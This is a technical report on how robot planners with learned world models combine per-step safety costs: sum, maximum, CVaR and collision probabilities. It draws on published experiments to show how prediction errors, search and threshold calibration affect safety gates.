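A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the model has seen too little data. More data removes only the second kind of uncertainty. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) use a planner that penalizes the first kind and rewards the second. The planner, Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization (RAZER, 2021), is called "zero-order" because its search, a form of the cross-entropy method, uses no derivatives.

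RAZER has an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a bell curve over possible next states. The average width of these curves measures randomness, because even a well-trained network cannot narrow them further. To measure ignorance, the planner has each network predict a path from its own average states and checks how much the networks' curves differ. It sums both measures over the horizon, with separate weights.

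The bonus sends the robot to places where it can collect useful data. If the planner rewarded both kinds of uncertainty, the robot might keep returning to a place where outcomes are merely random and learn nothing more. If it penalized both, the robot might avoid unfamiliar places and never find out whether they are safe.

RAZER does not make this distinction for safety constraints, since a collision is equally bad whatever the reason for the uncertainty. For each step, it uses the full range of predictions to estimate the probability of entering a forbidden region, and adds a large fixed penalty if that probability exceeds a limit δ, so the total penalty is proportional to the number of steps above the limit. If the penalty is large enough, one such step outweighs any progress on the task, as with a gate on the maximum. A plan with five such steps still scores worse than a plan with one.

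As described above, the step-by-step check does not account for risk that adds up across steps. If an accident can happen only once and has a 5% chance of happening at each of ten steps, the total risk is 50%, yet every step passes a 10% limit.

In one test, a simulated cube had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The shortest bridge had random side winds, and the longest had protective walls. Vlastelica and colleagues compared RAZER with PETS, a planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but scores a plan by its average cost over sampled futures. Using the same trained model as RAZER, PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. RAZER reached it in up to 96% of runs. When its penalty for randomness was very large, however, it only crept forward.

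A simulated robot arm learned to slide a box across the table and lift it only where its grip was reliable. A four-legged robot almost always stayed out of a forbidden area, but followed its targets slightly less accurately. In both tests, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so the results are evidence about the scoring rule and not about learned predictions.

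The penalty for randomness is less selective than CVaR because it applies even where the randomness is harmless, such as wind on a wide platform. It measures spread in the robot's state rather than in its cost, a choice that Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge is most questionable for this term. They defend it by arguing that highly random places are usually hard to control and that the measure remains valid when the task changes.

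### The worst moment in the worst futures

To compute the CVaR of the maximum cost, the planner takes the highest cost in each predicted future, then averages these maxima over the worst futures. Only the worst moment in each future counts, but the fraction of futures included in the average can be adjusted. The value of 0.7 in the ten-future example was calculated this way.

Chapman and colleagues define a safe set as the starting states from which some policy can keep the CVaR of the maximum cost at or below a threshold. With binary costs and α = 1, this CVaR is the probability of at least one violation. With graded costs and a smaller α, it also reflects how severe the violations are.

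CVaR is hard to minimize because the usual step-by-step methods do not apply. Which futures fall in the worst tenth depends on what has already happened, so a policy that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. A planner that recalculates CVaR at every decision therefore may not follow the policy that was optimal at the start.

*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) solves the problem exactly for policies that remember the highest cost so far, the same addition to the state that Zhao and colleagues use. For each of a range of values of s in the CVaR formula, the method finds the policy that minimizes the expected amount by which the maximum exceeds s, then keeps the best result. The paper demonstrates this on a stormwater system with two tanks, where the highest water level determines how much sewage might overflow.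 Designing for the worst conceivable storm can cost too much, so engineers can instead compare designs by their average peak water level over different fractions of the worst cases.

Two water levels are manageable, but the amount of computation explodes as the state grows. For a world model with hundreds of latent numbers, the exact method is out of reach. Chapman and colleagues offer an upper bound that needs no memory of past costs. In this report's notation it is

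CVaR of the maximum ≤ ln[(1/α) × expected sum of exp(βc)] / β

The soft maximum turns the maximum into a sum, and dividing by α accounts for the worst fraction of futures. The remaining expression inside the brackets is an ordinary expected total, with exp(βc) as the cost of each step, so standard methods can minimize it. The same solution works for every value of α.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a ten-step plan has a 1% chance of a single cost of 1 and otherwise has no cost. The CVaR of its maximum at 10% is 0.1, but the bound is 0.77 with β = 10. With a sharper soft maximum, β = 50, the bound rises to 0.95 because the exponential gives the rare cost almost all the weight. The designer has to tune β, and a gate based on the bound may reject many acceptable plans.

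A learned planner can also estimate the measure directly by simulating each candidate plan many times, recording the maximum cost in each simulation and averaging the highest maxima. Risk-Triggered Search evaluates 385 plans, so a similar search with 20 simulations per plan would need 7,700 simulations. The CVaR at 10% would then be the average of only two of the 20 maxima for each plan, and an accident with a probability of 1% would not occur in any of the 20 simulations 82% of the time.

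## Which measure fits which kind of harm

A predicted cost of 0.2 can mean that a robot will press on someone's arm with a fifth of the force that causes injury, that a gear will lose 0.2 micrometres of metal, or that a car has a 20% chance of crashing. A planner can use the same formula for all three, but the result is useful only if the formula suits what the cost represents.

### Severity and accumulated harm

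The maximum fits when the cost measures severity and a single event decides the outcome. Suppose a glass breaks under any force above 50 newtons. One knock of 60 newtons breaks it, but ten knocks of 10 newtons don't, even though their sum is larger.

The cost scale can also be less precise with the maximum, because the costs only have to put the steps in the right order of severity. Squaring every cost would not change how plans rank by their maximum, as long as no cost is negative. With a sum, the costs must also determine how many mild steps are as bad as one severe step. If the planner adds up depths of intrusion, ten steps at one centimetre are as bad as one step at ten centimetres. If the designer squares the depths first, a hundred steps at one centimetre are as bad as that one step. The choice between depth and squared depth is arbitrary unless the designer has evidence about the damage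 each depth causes.

The sum fits harm that builds up with each step, such as wear or radiation exposure. Using it means assuming that the damage from a step doesn't depend on earlier steps and doesn't fade.

Heat builds up in a motor, but it also fades. Suppose a motor keeps 80% of its excess heat from one step to the next, and each step of hard work adds one unit. Five hard steps in a row bring it to 3.4 units, but five hard steps with one rest step between them bring it to only 2.5, even though both add 5 units in total. If the motor burns out above a certain temperature, the planner should predict the temperature itself and limit its maximum, rather than limit the total heat added.

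### The chance of a collision

Now suppose the cost of a step is the chance of a collision at that step, given that none has happened before. Write p(1), …, p(H) for these conditional chances. The robot gets through the plan only if it gets through every step, so the survival chances multiply:

chance of a collision = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(H))

The steady plan from the first section, with 0.2 at each of ten steps, has a 0.8 chance of surviving each step and a 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, chance of surviving all ten. The table compares it with the spike plan and two other steady plans.

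| Plan | Sum | Maximum | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Steady at 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Steady at 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Spike of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

The steady plan becomes more dangerous than the spike plan at about 0.206 per step, but the sum ranks it as worse above 0.09 and the maximum only above 0.9. As a result, only the maximum ranks the two plans correctly at 0.1 per step, and only the sum does at 0.3. At 0.2, the plans are almost equally dangerous, yet the steady plan scores more than twice as high as the spike plan under the sum and less than a quarter as high under the maximum.

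A planner that adds costs can still rank plans exactly if the designer replaces each chance p with −ln(1 − p), because logarithms turn the product of the (1 − p) terms into a sum. The steady plan at 0.2 then scores 2.23 and the spike plan scores 2.30. A 5% limit on the chance of a collision becomes a limit of 0.051 on this total.

The length of a time step also matters. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) multiplies an event rate, in events per second, by the length of a short interval to get the chance of an event in that interval. If the planner halves its time steps, the chance of an event in each step also falls by about half. The steady plan would then have twenty steps at about 0.106, and its chance of a collision would still be 89%. Its sum would barely change, from 2.0 to 2.1, but its maximum would drop from 0.2 to 0.106. With penetration depth, as noted earlier,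 the sum changes instead.

### When the sum is close enough

By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. The sum of collision chances is therefore always an upper bound on the risk of collision. If the chances are conditional, as above, and add up to S, the sum is too high by at most S²/2. For ten steps at 1% each, the sum is 10% and the true risk is 9.6%. When the whole plan is allowed only a 1% risk, the overestimate is negligible and makes the plan slightly more cautious. The maximum would understate the risk of ten equal steps almost tenfold.

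*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the same inequality to connect limits on the probability of collision with the CMDP. If each unsafe step costs 1, other steps cost 0, and costs aren't discounted, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. This is at least as large as the probability of at least one unsafe step, so an expected total of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of trajectories contain a violation. The usual benchmark limit of 25 doesn't usefully bound this probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

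The expected number of unsafe steps is a loose upper bound on the probability of any violation when violations last many steps. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of spending ten steps in an unsafe region, and another is certain to spend one step there. Both have an expected total of 1. Treating them as equal is reasonable if the harm grows with exposure, but if entering the region at all destroys the robot, the second policy is ten times as likely to destroy it. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) handles this kind of harm by applying a fixed penalty once if a trajectory becomes unsafe, regardless of how long it stays unsafe.

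### What each chance is conditional on

The survival formula gives the wrong answer if each step's chance is not conditional on there being no earlier collision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pedestrian is about to step into a car's path and stay there for four time steps. The chance that the pedestrian is in the way is then 0.5 at every step. Multiplying the survival chances gives a 94% chance of a collision, and adding the four chances gives 2.0, but the right answer is 50%, which here is the maximum. The conditional chances are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, because a pedestrian who does not step out at once will not do so later. With these numbers, the sum, the maximum and the survival formula all give 50%.

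If each step's predicted chance of a violation is not conditional on there being none earlier, the chance of at least one violation over the whole plan lies between the maximum and the sum of those predictions. With ten steps at 5% each, it is 5% if the same futures have a violation at every step, about 40% if the steps are independent and 50% if no future has more than one violation. The per-step chances alone are not enough to determine which case applies. A network trained on ordinary binary labels predicts unconditional chances unless its training episodes stop at the first violation.

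Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured how large the error can be when collision chances at points along a path are combined. They planned paths for a simulated robot that drifts randomly around its intended route, aiming for a 1% chance of collision. On one set of obstacles, the true chance was 1.01%. Adding the chances at each point gave 22.67%, and estimating the risk by multiplying the chances of surviving each point gave 20.35%. An approximate method that calculated each chance assuming the previous point was safe gave 2.04%. The sum can therefore be far too high even when the true risk is small, if neighbouring points share the same danger.

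Checking more points made the first two estimates worse. In Janson and colleagues' setting, every point on a path has some minimum chance of a collision, so as points are added, the sum grows without limit and the product estimate approaches 100%. A gate with any fixed limit would eventually reject every path. They add that such estimates may still compare paths well, so they can be useful as penalties even when too inaccurate for a gate.

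Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, compared several rules on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One video game. For the reference value, they sampled 2,000 possible paths of the other car and counted those that led to a collision within six seconds. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

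| Rule for combining chances over time | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weiss and Behl's event rate | 6.5 |
| Sum, with the other car represented by particles | 13.5 |
| Discounted sum | 39.8 |
| Product, assuming independent steps | 45.0 |
| Maximum, with both cars simplified to circles | 47.7 |

The maximum performs poorly, but much of the error may come from the circles, which count near passes as collisions. The two sums also differ widely, so both the estimate for each moment and the rule for combining the estimates matter.

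Weiss and Behl's method is itself an approximation. They want the event rate conditional on no earlier collision, but calculating it would require the joint distribution of the other car's positions over time. Instead, they use the odds of a collision at each moment, P/(1 − P), as the rate. Odds have no unit of time, so the estimate would change if an engineer measured time in milliseconds instead of seconds. The formula had low error on these races, but that doesn't show it would suit slower traffic.

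Sampling whole futures avoids the problem. The planner checks each imagined trajectory for a collision and calculates the share that have one. This is the same as taking the maximum binary cost within each future and then averaging across futures, so here the maximum gives the right probability. The method requires a world model whose futures stay consistent over time. Huang tested this consistency on simulated videos in which an object could turn up, turn down or go straight. A model that chose among these futures separately at each step gave them roughly the right probabilities, but 99.6% of its sampled sequences switched from one future to another at least once. A model that chose once for the whole sequence never switched.

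### Limits per step and limits on the whole plan

Like RAZER's step-by-step check, a gate on the maximum chance can miss small risks that add up. A conditional chance of 1% per step comes to 63% over a hundred steps.

*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) recommends checking each point of a path separately, because sums and products over the path tend to be overly conservative. Janson and colleagues' figures support that criticism, but they don't justify checking points separately in general. The largest chance of harm at any single point is only a lower bound on the chance of harm over the whole path, and the two are close only when mostly the same possible futures are dangerous all along the path.

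A designer can limit a whole plan's risk by giving each step a share of the permitted risk as its own limit. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the permitted risk equally. If a ten-step plan is allowed 5%, each step gets 0.5%, and Boole's inequality guarantees that the total stays within 5%. But an equal division rejects a plan with one step at 4% and nine at zero, even though its total risk is 4%.

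The motion planner p-Chekov, in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020), moves part of the allowance from one point of the path to another. If the allowance can be divided freely, some division covers the chance of harm at every point exactly when those chances add up to no more than the total allowance. Limiting the sum therefore gives the same guarantee as limiting the maximum to an equal share, and it allows more plans. It can still be stricter than necessary. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports experiments showing that limiting this sum, known as Boole's bound, can make a policy much safer than the designer asked for.

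Neither kind of limit covers what happens between the moments the planner checks. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out that even the sum can therefore be lower than the true risk. As with cost budgets, a limit on each plan does not limit the risk of the whole task. If a robot carries out a hundred plans in full at a 5% risk each, an accident is almost certain.

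### Sum and maximum in the same driving planner

*CorrRisk-WM* adds up risks over time and takes the maximum over other road users. For each of 16 candidate paths, it marks out a corridor of free space and divides the next two seconds into four slices. It then predicts whether each road user will enter the corridor, or come within half a metre, one metre or two metres of it.

As the survival formula requires, each of its chances is conditional: it is the chance that a road user first intrudes in this slice, given the present scene, the candidate's corridor and no intrusion in earlier slices. The planner multiplies each chance by the chance of reaching that slice without an intrusion. If the conditional chance is 0.1 in each of four slices, the results are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so adding their chances gives the exact total, about 34%, which matches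 the survival formula. The total is never below the largest conditional chance, so a brief spike is not lost in the sum.

The network also predicts the probability that an intrusion is under way in each slice, whether or not it began earlier. Adding those probabilities would count the same pedestrian up to four times if they stay in the corridor.

Taking the maximum over road users is less exact. Suppose one path passes three pedestrians, each with an independent 30% chance of stepping into the corridor, and another passes a single pedestrian with a 40% chance. A planner using the maximum would choose the first path, although the chance that at least one of the three pedestrians steps out is 66%. Weiss and Behl suggest adding the event rates of several opponents, which would account for the combined risk if the opponents move independently.

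The predicted events are entries into a corridor, and a car can enter the edge of a wide corridor without touching anything. The predictions also don't account for other drivers' reactions. The training data pair every candidate path with the same recorded traffic, so the model cannot learn that a driver would brake if the planner's car pulled out.

On 29,176 recorded traffic scenes, the path chosen using *CorrRisk-WM*'s predictions overlapped with another road user in 4.88% of cases, compared with 5.31% to 8.07% for four other predictors. All five used the same selection rule, so the test compares predictions, not ways of combining them. Yet *CorrRisk-WM* had the largest squared error in its intrusion probabilities. Its planner rescales the risks across the candidate paths and combines them with progress in one score, so the relative risks of the paths matter more than the accuracy of each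 probability. A gate that had to keep risk below 5% would also need accurate probabilities.

### When accidents differ in severity

A planner that uses only probabilities treats a 30% chance of a scrape the same as a 30% chance of a high-speed crash. *CorrRisk-WM* predicts the depth, duration and severity of intrusions but leaves them out of the score. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) combines probability with damage. For each moment, it multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would cause and by the probability that no event has happened yet. The sum over time is the expected damage of the first event.

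If only the first event counts, adding a hazard to a plan can improve its score. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of a crash with a damage of 100 at step 7, so its expected damage is 2. Now add a 50% chance of a scrape with a damage of 1 at step 3. The crash now counts only in the half of futures without a scrape, so the total falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. This total is correct if the car stops after a scrape, but too low if it drives on.

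A designer who mainly wants to prevent severe accidents can limit their probability directly. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) limits the probability that the largest constraint value over the whole trajectory exceeds zero. If that value is the predicted impact force minus the highest acceptable force, the planner finds the worst impact in each sampled future and rejects the plan when that impact is too strong in too many futures. An unlikely crash then still counts toward the limit when a scrape is more likely, and the limit applies to the plan as a whole.

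## What prediction errors do to the maximum

A planner has only predicted costs, and every prediction is partly wrong. The maximum is the highest prediction in the plan, which may be the highest only because of an error. Critics of the maximum therefore expect false alarms. Missed dangers also occur, because a planner that searches through many plans tends to pick one whose danger the model underestimates.

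### How noise raises the maximum

Suppose each predicted cost is the true cost plus an independent random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is then right on average, but the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54, and the largest of fifty averages 2.25. The sum of the errors averages zero for a plan of any length, but its spread grows with the length.

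| Steps | Average of the largest error | Average of the summed errors | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0 | 7.07 |

The steady plan has a true cost of 0.2 at each of ten steps. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, its predicted maximum averages 0.35. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 rejects the plan 82% of the time, although its true maximum is only 0.2. A limit of 3.0 on the sum would reject it less than once in a thousand times but would also admit the spike plan.

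The spike plan has almost no such bias. Its dangerous step has a true cost of 0.9 and its other steps have a true cost of 0, so only an enormous error could make another step the maximum, and the predicted maximum averages 0.9. A designer therefore can't correct the bias by subtracting the same amount from every plan's maximum. Subtracting 0.15 would be about right for the steady plan but would make the spike plan look safer than it is.

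Noise also weakens one advantage of the maximum, which is that its threshold means the same thing at any horizon. If the steady plan grows from ten steps to fifty, its true maximum stays at 0.2, but its average predicted maximum rises from about 0.35 to 0.42.

### False alarms add up

If a detector wrongly flags 2% of safe steps and its errors are independent, a plan with 15 safe steps has a probability of 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of raising no alarm. The other 26% of such plans trigger at least one alarm, and a gate on the maximum rejects them. To reduce the false-alarm rate for whole plans to 2%, the designer would need a rate of about 0.13% per step.

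The detector is also more likely to catch a real danger when it has several chances to raise an alarm. If a hazard lasts three steps and the detector has an independent 70% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one 97% of the time.

However, errors at neighbouring steps are rarely independent. A model that predicts a wall in the wrong place will probably do so at every step. If the errors are identical throughout a 15-step plan, the false-alarm rate is still 2%, because either every step triggers an alarm or none does. Boole's inequality limits the rate to 30% however the errors are related, so the 26% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

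Correlation between errors reduces the maximum's bias but makes the sum more variable, because correlated errors cancel less than independent ones. If every pair of errors in a ten-step plan has a correlation of 0.5, the average largest error falls from 1.54 to 1.09, but the standard deviation of the sum rises from 3.16 to 7.4. If the errors are identical, the maximum has no bias and the sum's standard deviation is 10.

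### Errors that grow with the horizon

Each step of a rollout starts from the state predicted for the step before, so errors build up. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on this growth for a model with linear dynamics. The error at step H is at most the largest one-step error multiplied by a factor. This factor is the sum of H terms, one for each step, and each term is the size of that step's error at step H relative to its original size. If errors carry over unchanged, the factor for ten steps is 10. It is about 4.5 if each step shrinks the existing error by a fifth, and about 16 if each step enlarges it by a tenth.

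A gate on the maximum is sensitive to this growth because the noisiest predictions are the most likely to cross the threshold. In an invented example, every step truly costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the standard deviation of the error rises steadily from 0.02 at step 1 to 0.2 at step 10. If the errors are independent, about 3% of plans trigger a false alarm within the first five steps, and 44% do within all ten. Positively correlated errors would lower both figures, but most false alarms would still come from late steps, and a planner that replans often may never execute those steps.

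Late steps can make a planner reject a plan unnecessarily even when the prediction is correct. In one run that Deng and colleagues examined, a gripper needed only four more steps to bring a block safely to its goal. Risk-Triggered Search rejected the plan because its later actions left the permitted area, although the episode would have ended before the robot carried them out.

A designer can use a shorter horizon or a higher threshold for late steps, but then the gate also misses more real dangers late in the plan.

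### How search finds underestimated danger

A search compares many plans, and the one that looks safest may look that way only because of a prediction error. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

A planner might search 385 plans, each with nine harmless steps and one dangerous step whose true cost is 0.5. If the prediction errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest predicted maximum among the plans is about 0.2. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 would accept the plan with that maximum, although all 385 are equally dangerous.

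If the true cost is instead 0.5 at all ten steps, a plan looks safe only if the model underestimates every step, and the lowest predicted maximum among the 385 plans is about 0.51. The upward bias from taking the highest of ten steps almost cancels the downward bias from taking the lowest of 385 plans. With independent errors, the maximum therefore protects well against this kind of selection when the danger lasts but poorly when it is brief, even though the case for using the maximum is strongest for brief, severe dangers.

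A sum does no better with brief dangers, because errors at the nine harmless steps can lower the total further. Neither rule helps if one mistake hides the danger at every step. The survey gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle that its internal state no longer represents. The model predicts a clear path, so all the predicted costs are low, and so are their sum and maximum.

You and colleagues call a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost a "hole". They study a planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and prove that

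extra true cost of the chosen plan ≤ overestimate for the best plan + depth of the deepest hole

The extra cost is the amount by which the chosen plan's true cost exceeds that of the best plan, the one with the lowest true cost. The proof uses only the fact that the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's predicted cost. The costs in the proof are distances from the goal, but the argument works for any score, including a maximum safety cost.

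Their conclusion that only underestimates matter is stronger than the inequality allows. If two plans have true costs of 1 and 2 and the model predicts 3 and 2, the planner picks the worse plan even though the model underestimated neither. A gate, though, can pass a dangerous plan only if the model underestimates that plan's maximum, while an overestimate can only cause the gate to reject a safe plan.

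Improving the model's average accuracy may not remove the holes, because a search can reach states that are rare or absent in the training data. In experiments by You and colleagues, the planner's success rate differed by up to 14 percentage points between models with similar one-step errors. The researchers suggest collecting data in the unfamiliar states or penalizing plans that lead there.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example of such a search on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. As the cross-entropy method refined its plan, the predicted goal cost fell from 4.75, the value for an expert's actions, to 4.40. The plan also moved away from the expert's actions, and its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is a single example, and it concerns a goal cost rather than a safety cost. It suggests a possible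 failure but doesn't prove one, since a plan can differ from an expert's and still work.

There is also evidence that the problem can be small. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trained a network to predict a simulated robot's distance from the nearest violation. At each step of a plan, the part of this distance beyond a safety margin could shrink by at most 5%. This check rejects a plan if any step breaks the limit, as a gate on a maximum does.

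With margins of at least 0.1 metres, about one in 2,500 plans that passed the check was followed by a violation within the planning horizon, compared with one in 33 plans that failed it. These figures are for a planner that refines a sampled plan with gradients. Two planners that only sample showed the same pattern, even though each tried more than 390,000 action sequences per decision. For every planner, 93–98% of violations followed a plan that had failed the check.

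In these tests, search seldom led to an accident by exploiting an underestimated danger. The robots still had a violation in 21–25% of episodes in the main comparison, mostly because the planner found no plan that passed and had no safe fallback. The rarity of accidents from underestimated dangers may depend on the signal, since the training data included direct measurements of distance.

### How well Risk-Triggered Search detects danger

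Deng and colleagues tested their detector without the controller. In the comparison of equal-sized networks described earlier, predicted rollouts raised ranking accuracy to 0.791 on both the two-room task and the jointed arm. Each task had 128 starting states, with 17 plans tested from each. The 95% intervals for the two improvements are 0.145 to 0.337 and 0.119 to 0.405.

The detectors built for each task ranked plans better still. The table also gives their results at a fixed threshold.

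| Task | Ranking accuracy | Dangerous plans caught | Safe plans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0.901 | 91.45% | 6.01% |
| Jointed arm | 0.962 | 94.85% | 2.49% |
| Maze | 0.982 | 95.98% | 11.14% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.985 | 96.42% | 2.79% |
| Moving a cube | 0.926 | 78.79% | 9.44% |

The cube results are based on only 99 dangerous plans. For the pushing task, the detector covers only the next five steps, and Deng and colleagues used the threshold for this analysis, not to control the robot.

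These false-alarm rates are for whole plans, so they already include any compounding over the plan's steps. On the two-room task, a rate of 6% per plan would mean about 1.2% for each of the five blocks if their errors were independent.

A detector with a high detection rate can still accept many dangerous plans when most candidates are dangerous. If 90% of 385 candidates on the two-room task were dangerous, the detector would miss about 30 of them and correctly accept about 36 safe ones, so nearly half of the eligible plans would be dangerous. The 90% is hypothetical, but a high share is plausible because the search starts only after an alarm and samples plans close to the one that caused it. The planner then picks the eligible plan nearest to that rejected plan, which may favour plans that only just pass.

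On the jointed arm, the detector caught about 95% of dangerous plans, but the robot still broke a safety rule in 37.83% of runs, compared with 84.50% without the search. Missed dangers may explain some of these violations, but so may this task's limit of four searches per run, after which the robot followed the original controller regardless of the risk.

### Changing the danger signal

Prediction errors matter less if the predicted quantity is closely tied to the harm. Wang (2026) tested this in *Learning from World Feedback* with a simulated robot that crosses a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner compares 50 ten-step plans and adds a danger penalty to each plan's final distance from the goal. With the planner and world model fixed, Wang ran the same 200 episodes with each version of the penalty. Without a penalty, the robot collided in 26% of episodes.

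The main text describes the comparison as one between danger signals, but the appendix shows that the rule for combining each signal over time also changed.

| Danger signal | How the planner combines it over the plan | Collisions, penalty weight 1 | Collisions, penalty weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the world model | Average over steps | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | Sum over steps | 16% | 14% |
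| Time to collision | First step with less than 0.4 metres of clearance | 12% | 11% |
| Predicted clearance | Minimum over steps | 4% | 1% |

Penalizing uncertainty made the robot collide more often. Wang attributes this to the model often being most certain near danger. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the obstacle's motion was easy to predict, while predictions in open space could be uncertain but harmless. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles. RAZER's penalty for randomness worked on the lava bridges because the random wind there was itself the danger.

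The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, and Wang reports no statistical test of it. The difference between uncertainty and the collision predictor, 34% against 14%, is much larger and clearly significant in a paired test. This supports the view that the danger signal matters more than the aggregation rule, since a signal almost unrelated to danger is unlikely to become useful under a different rule.

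The experiment varied both the predicted quantity and how the predictions were combined, so it doesn't show that aggregation is unimportant. The lowest collision rate came from a minimum clearance, which is equivalent to a maximum if the cost is clearance with its sign reversed. The collision predictor used a sum and did worse, so the results could also support judging a plan by its worst moment. Separating the two effects would require also testing the maximum of the predicted collision probabilities and the average clearance.

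The signals also use different inputs. The clearance calculation uses a map of the obstacles, held at their current positions. The collision predictor's listed inputs are the robot's position, heading, velocities and action. They include nothing about the obstacles, which move to new places in every episode. The predictor's reported ranking accuracy of 0.97 is hard to explain from those inputs alone.

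Deng and colleagues tested the signal more cleanly, because they kept the gate on the maximum and changed only how the detector perceived the maze. When the detector used the world model's general description of the scene, it caught 60.45% of dangerous plans, and the robot broke a rule in 46.88% of runs. When the detector also received a small map of the obstacles around each predicted position, it caught 95.98% of dangerous plans, and the robot broke a rule in 3.12% of runs. The test covered 64 maze tasks that the team also used during development. A better signal can therefore make a very large difference under the same aggregation, but the test didn't measure the effect of changing the aggregation.

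### Why ranking well is not enough

Wang also points out that an error shared by every candidate plan doesn't change their ranking. If the model overestimates every plan's danger by 0.2, a planner that penalizes predicted danger still picks the same plan. This may help explain why three world models earned similar rewards with the same planner, even though their prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two.

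A constant error in predicted costs can change a gate's decisions, because the gate compares each plan with a fixed threshold. Adding 0.2 to every predicted cost could make it reject every plan, and subtracting 0.2 could make it admit dangerous ones. A gate therefore needs calibrated predictions, which match how often or how severely harm occurs. For example, about 20% of the steps that a calibrated violation detector scores at 0.2 are violations.

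Calibrating each step does not calibrate the maximum, because small false-alarm rates can add up over the plan. A more direct method is to collect safe plans, calculate each one's predicted maximum and set the threshold at, for example, the 98th percentile of those maxima. About 2% of similar safe plans will then exceed the threshold, however their errors are correlated over time. This method limits false alarms but does not estimate how many dangerous plans will pass.

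On the pushing task, Deng and colleagues set thresholds at different percentiles of the scores that the original controller's safe plans received, then measured both kinds of error.

| Percentile used for the threshold | Dangerous candidates caught | Safe original plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 98th | 3.51% | 0 of 242 |
| 95th | 96.42% | 8 of 242 |
| 90th | 96.49% | 17 of 242 |

All three rows use the same detector, with the same near-perfect ranking. A small change in the percentile takes the gate from missing almost every danger to catching almost all of them. These percentiles also depend on the few safe plans with the highest scores, so a small calibration set can easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

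In a further test on the same task, Deng and colleagues chose new thresholds from 128 episodes and tested them on 128 others. The gate caught three of five dangerous original plans, up from none, but it also rejected 18 of 246 safe ones, up from three. Violations fell from 10.68% of runs to 8.85%, but more runs ended without reaching the goal.

A threshold calibrated on ordinary plans can also fail on the plans that a search selects, because these are the most likely to have errors that make them look safer than they are. The designer should therefore also test the threshold on plans selected by the search. This test needs many runs, because even if 300 independent runs have no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

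A safety margin can compensate for some underestimates. On the easier of two navigation tasks, widening the margin from zero to half a metre cut Younger's violation rate from 57% to 7% of episodes. On the harder task, which has more obstacles, the rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but rose to 43% with a margin of half a metre. At that widest margin, the planner settled on a plan that still broke the constraint at 26% of its steps, which suggests that often no acceptable plan was nearby.

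## What the maximum costs in task performance, and how to recover it

A gate on the maximum rejects a whole plan if the predicted cost of one step is too high, even if that prediction is a false alarm. The robot loses little as long as another good plan passes. If every plan that leads to the goal has such a step, the robot stands still, takes a long detour or runs out of time.

Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide tries to pass between two people with 2.4 metres of free space between them. Its world model assumes that each person could move up to 20 centimetres per step in any direction, so the guaranteed gap shrinks by 40 centimetres per step, to 80 centimetres after four steps and 40 after five. Every plan that has the robot in the gap at step five or later fails. The robot can't wait nearby for a better chance either. Each person might move two metres over a ten-step horizon, so every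 plan that ends within two metres of either person also fails. If the robot covers 40 centimetres per step, it never gets through, even if both people stand still.

### The freezing robot

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described it in planners for robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

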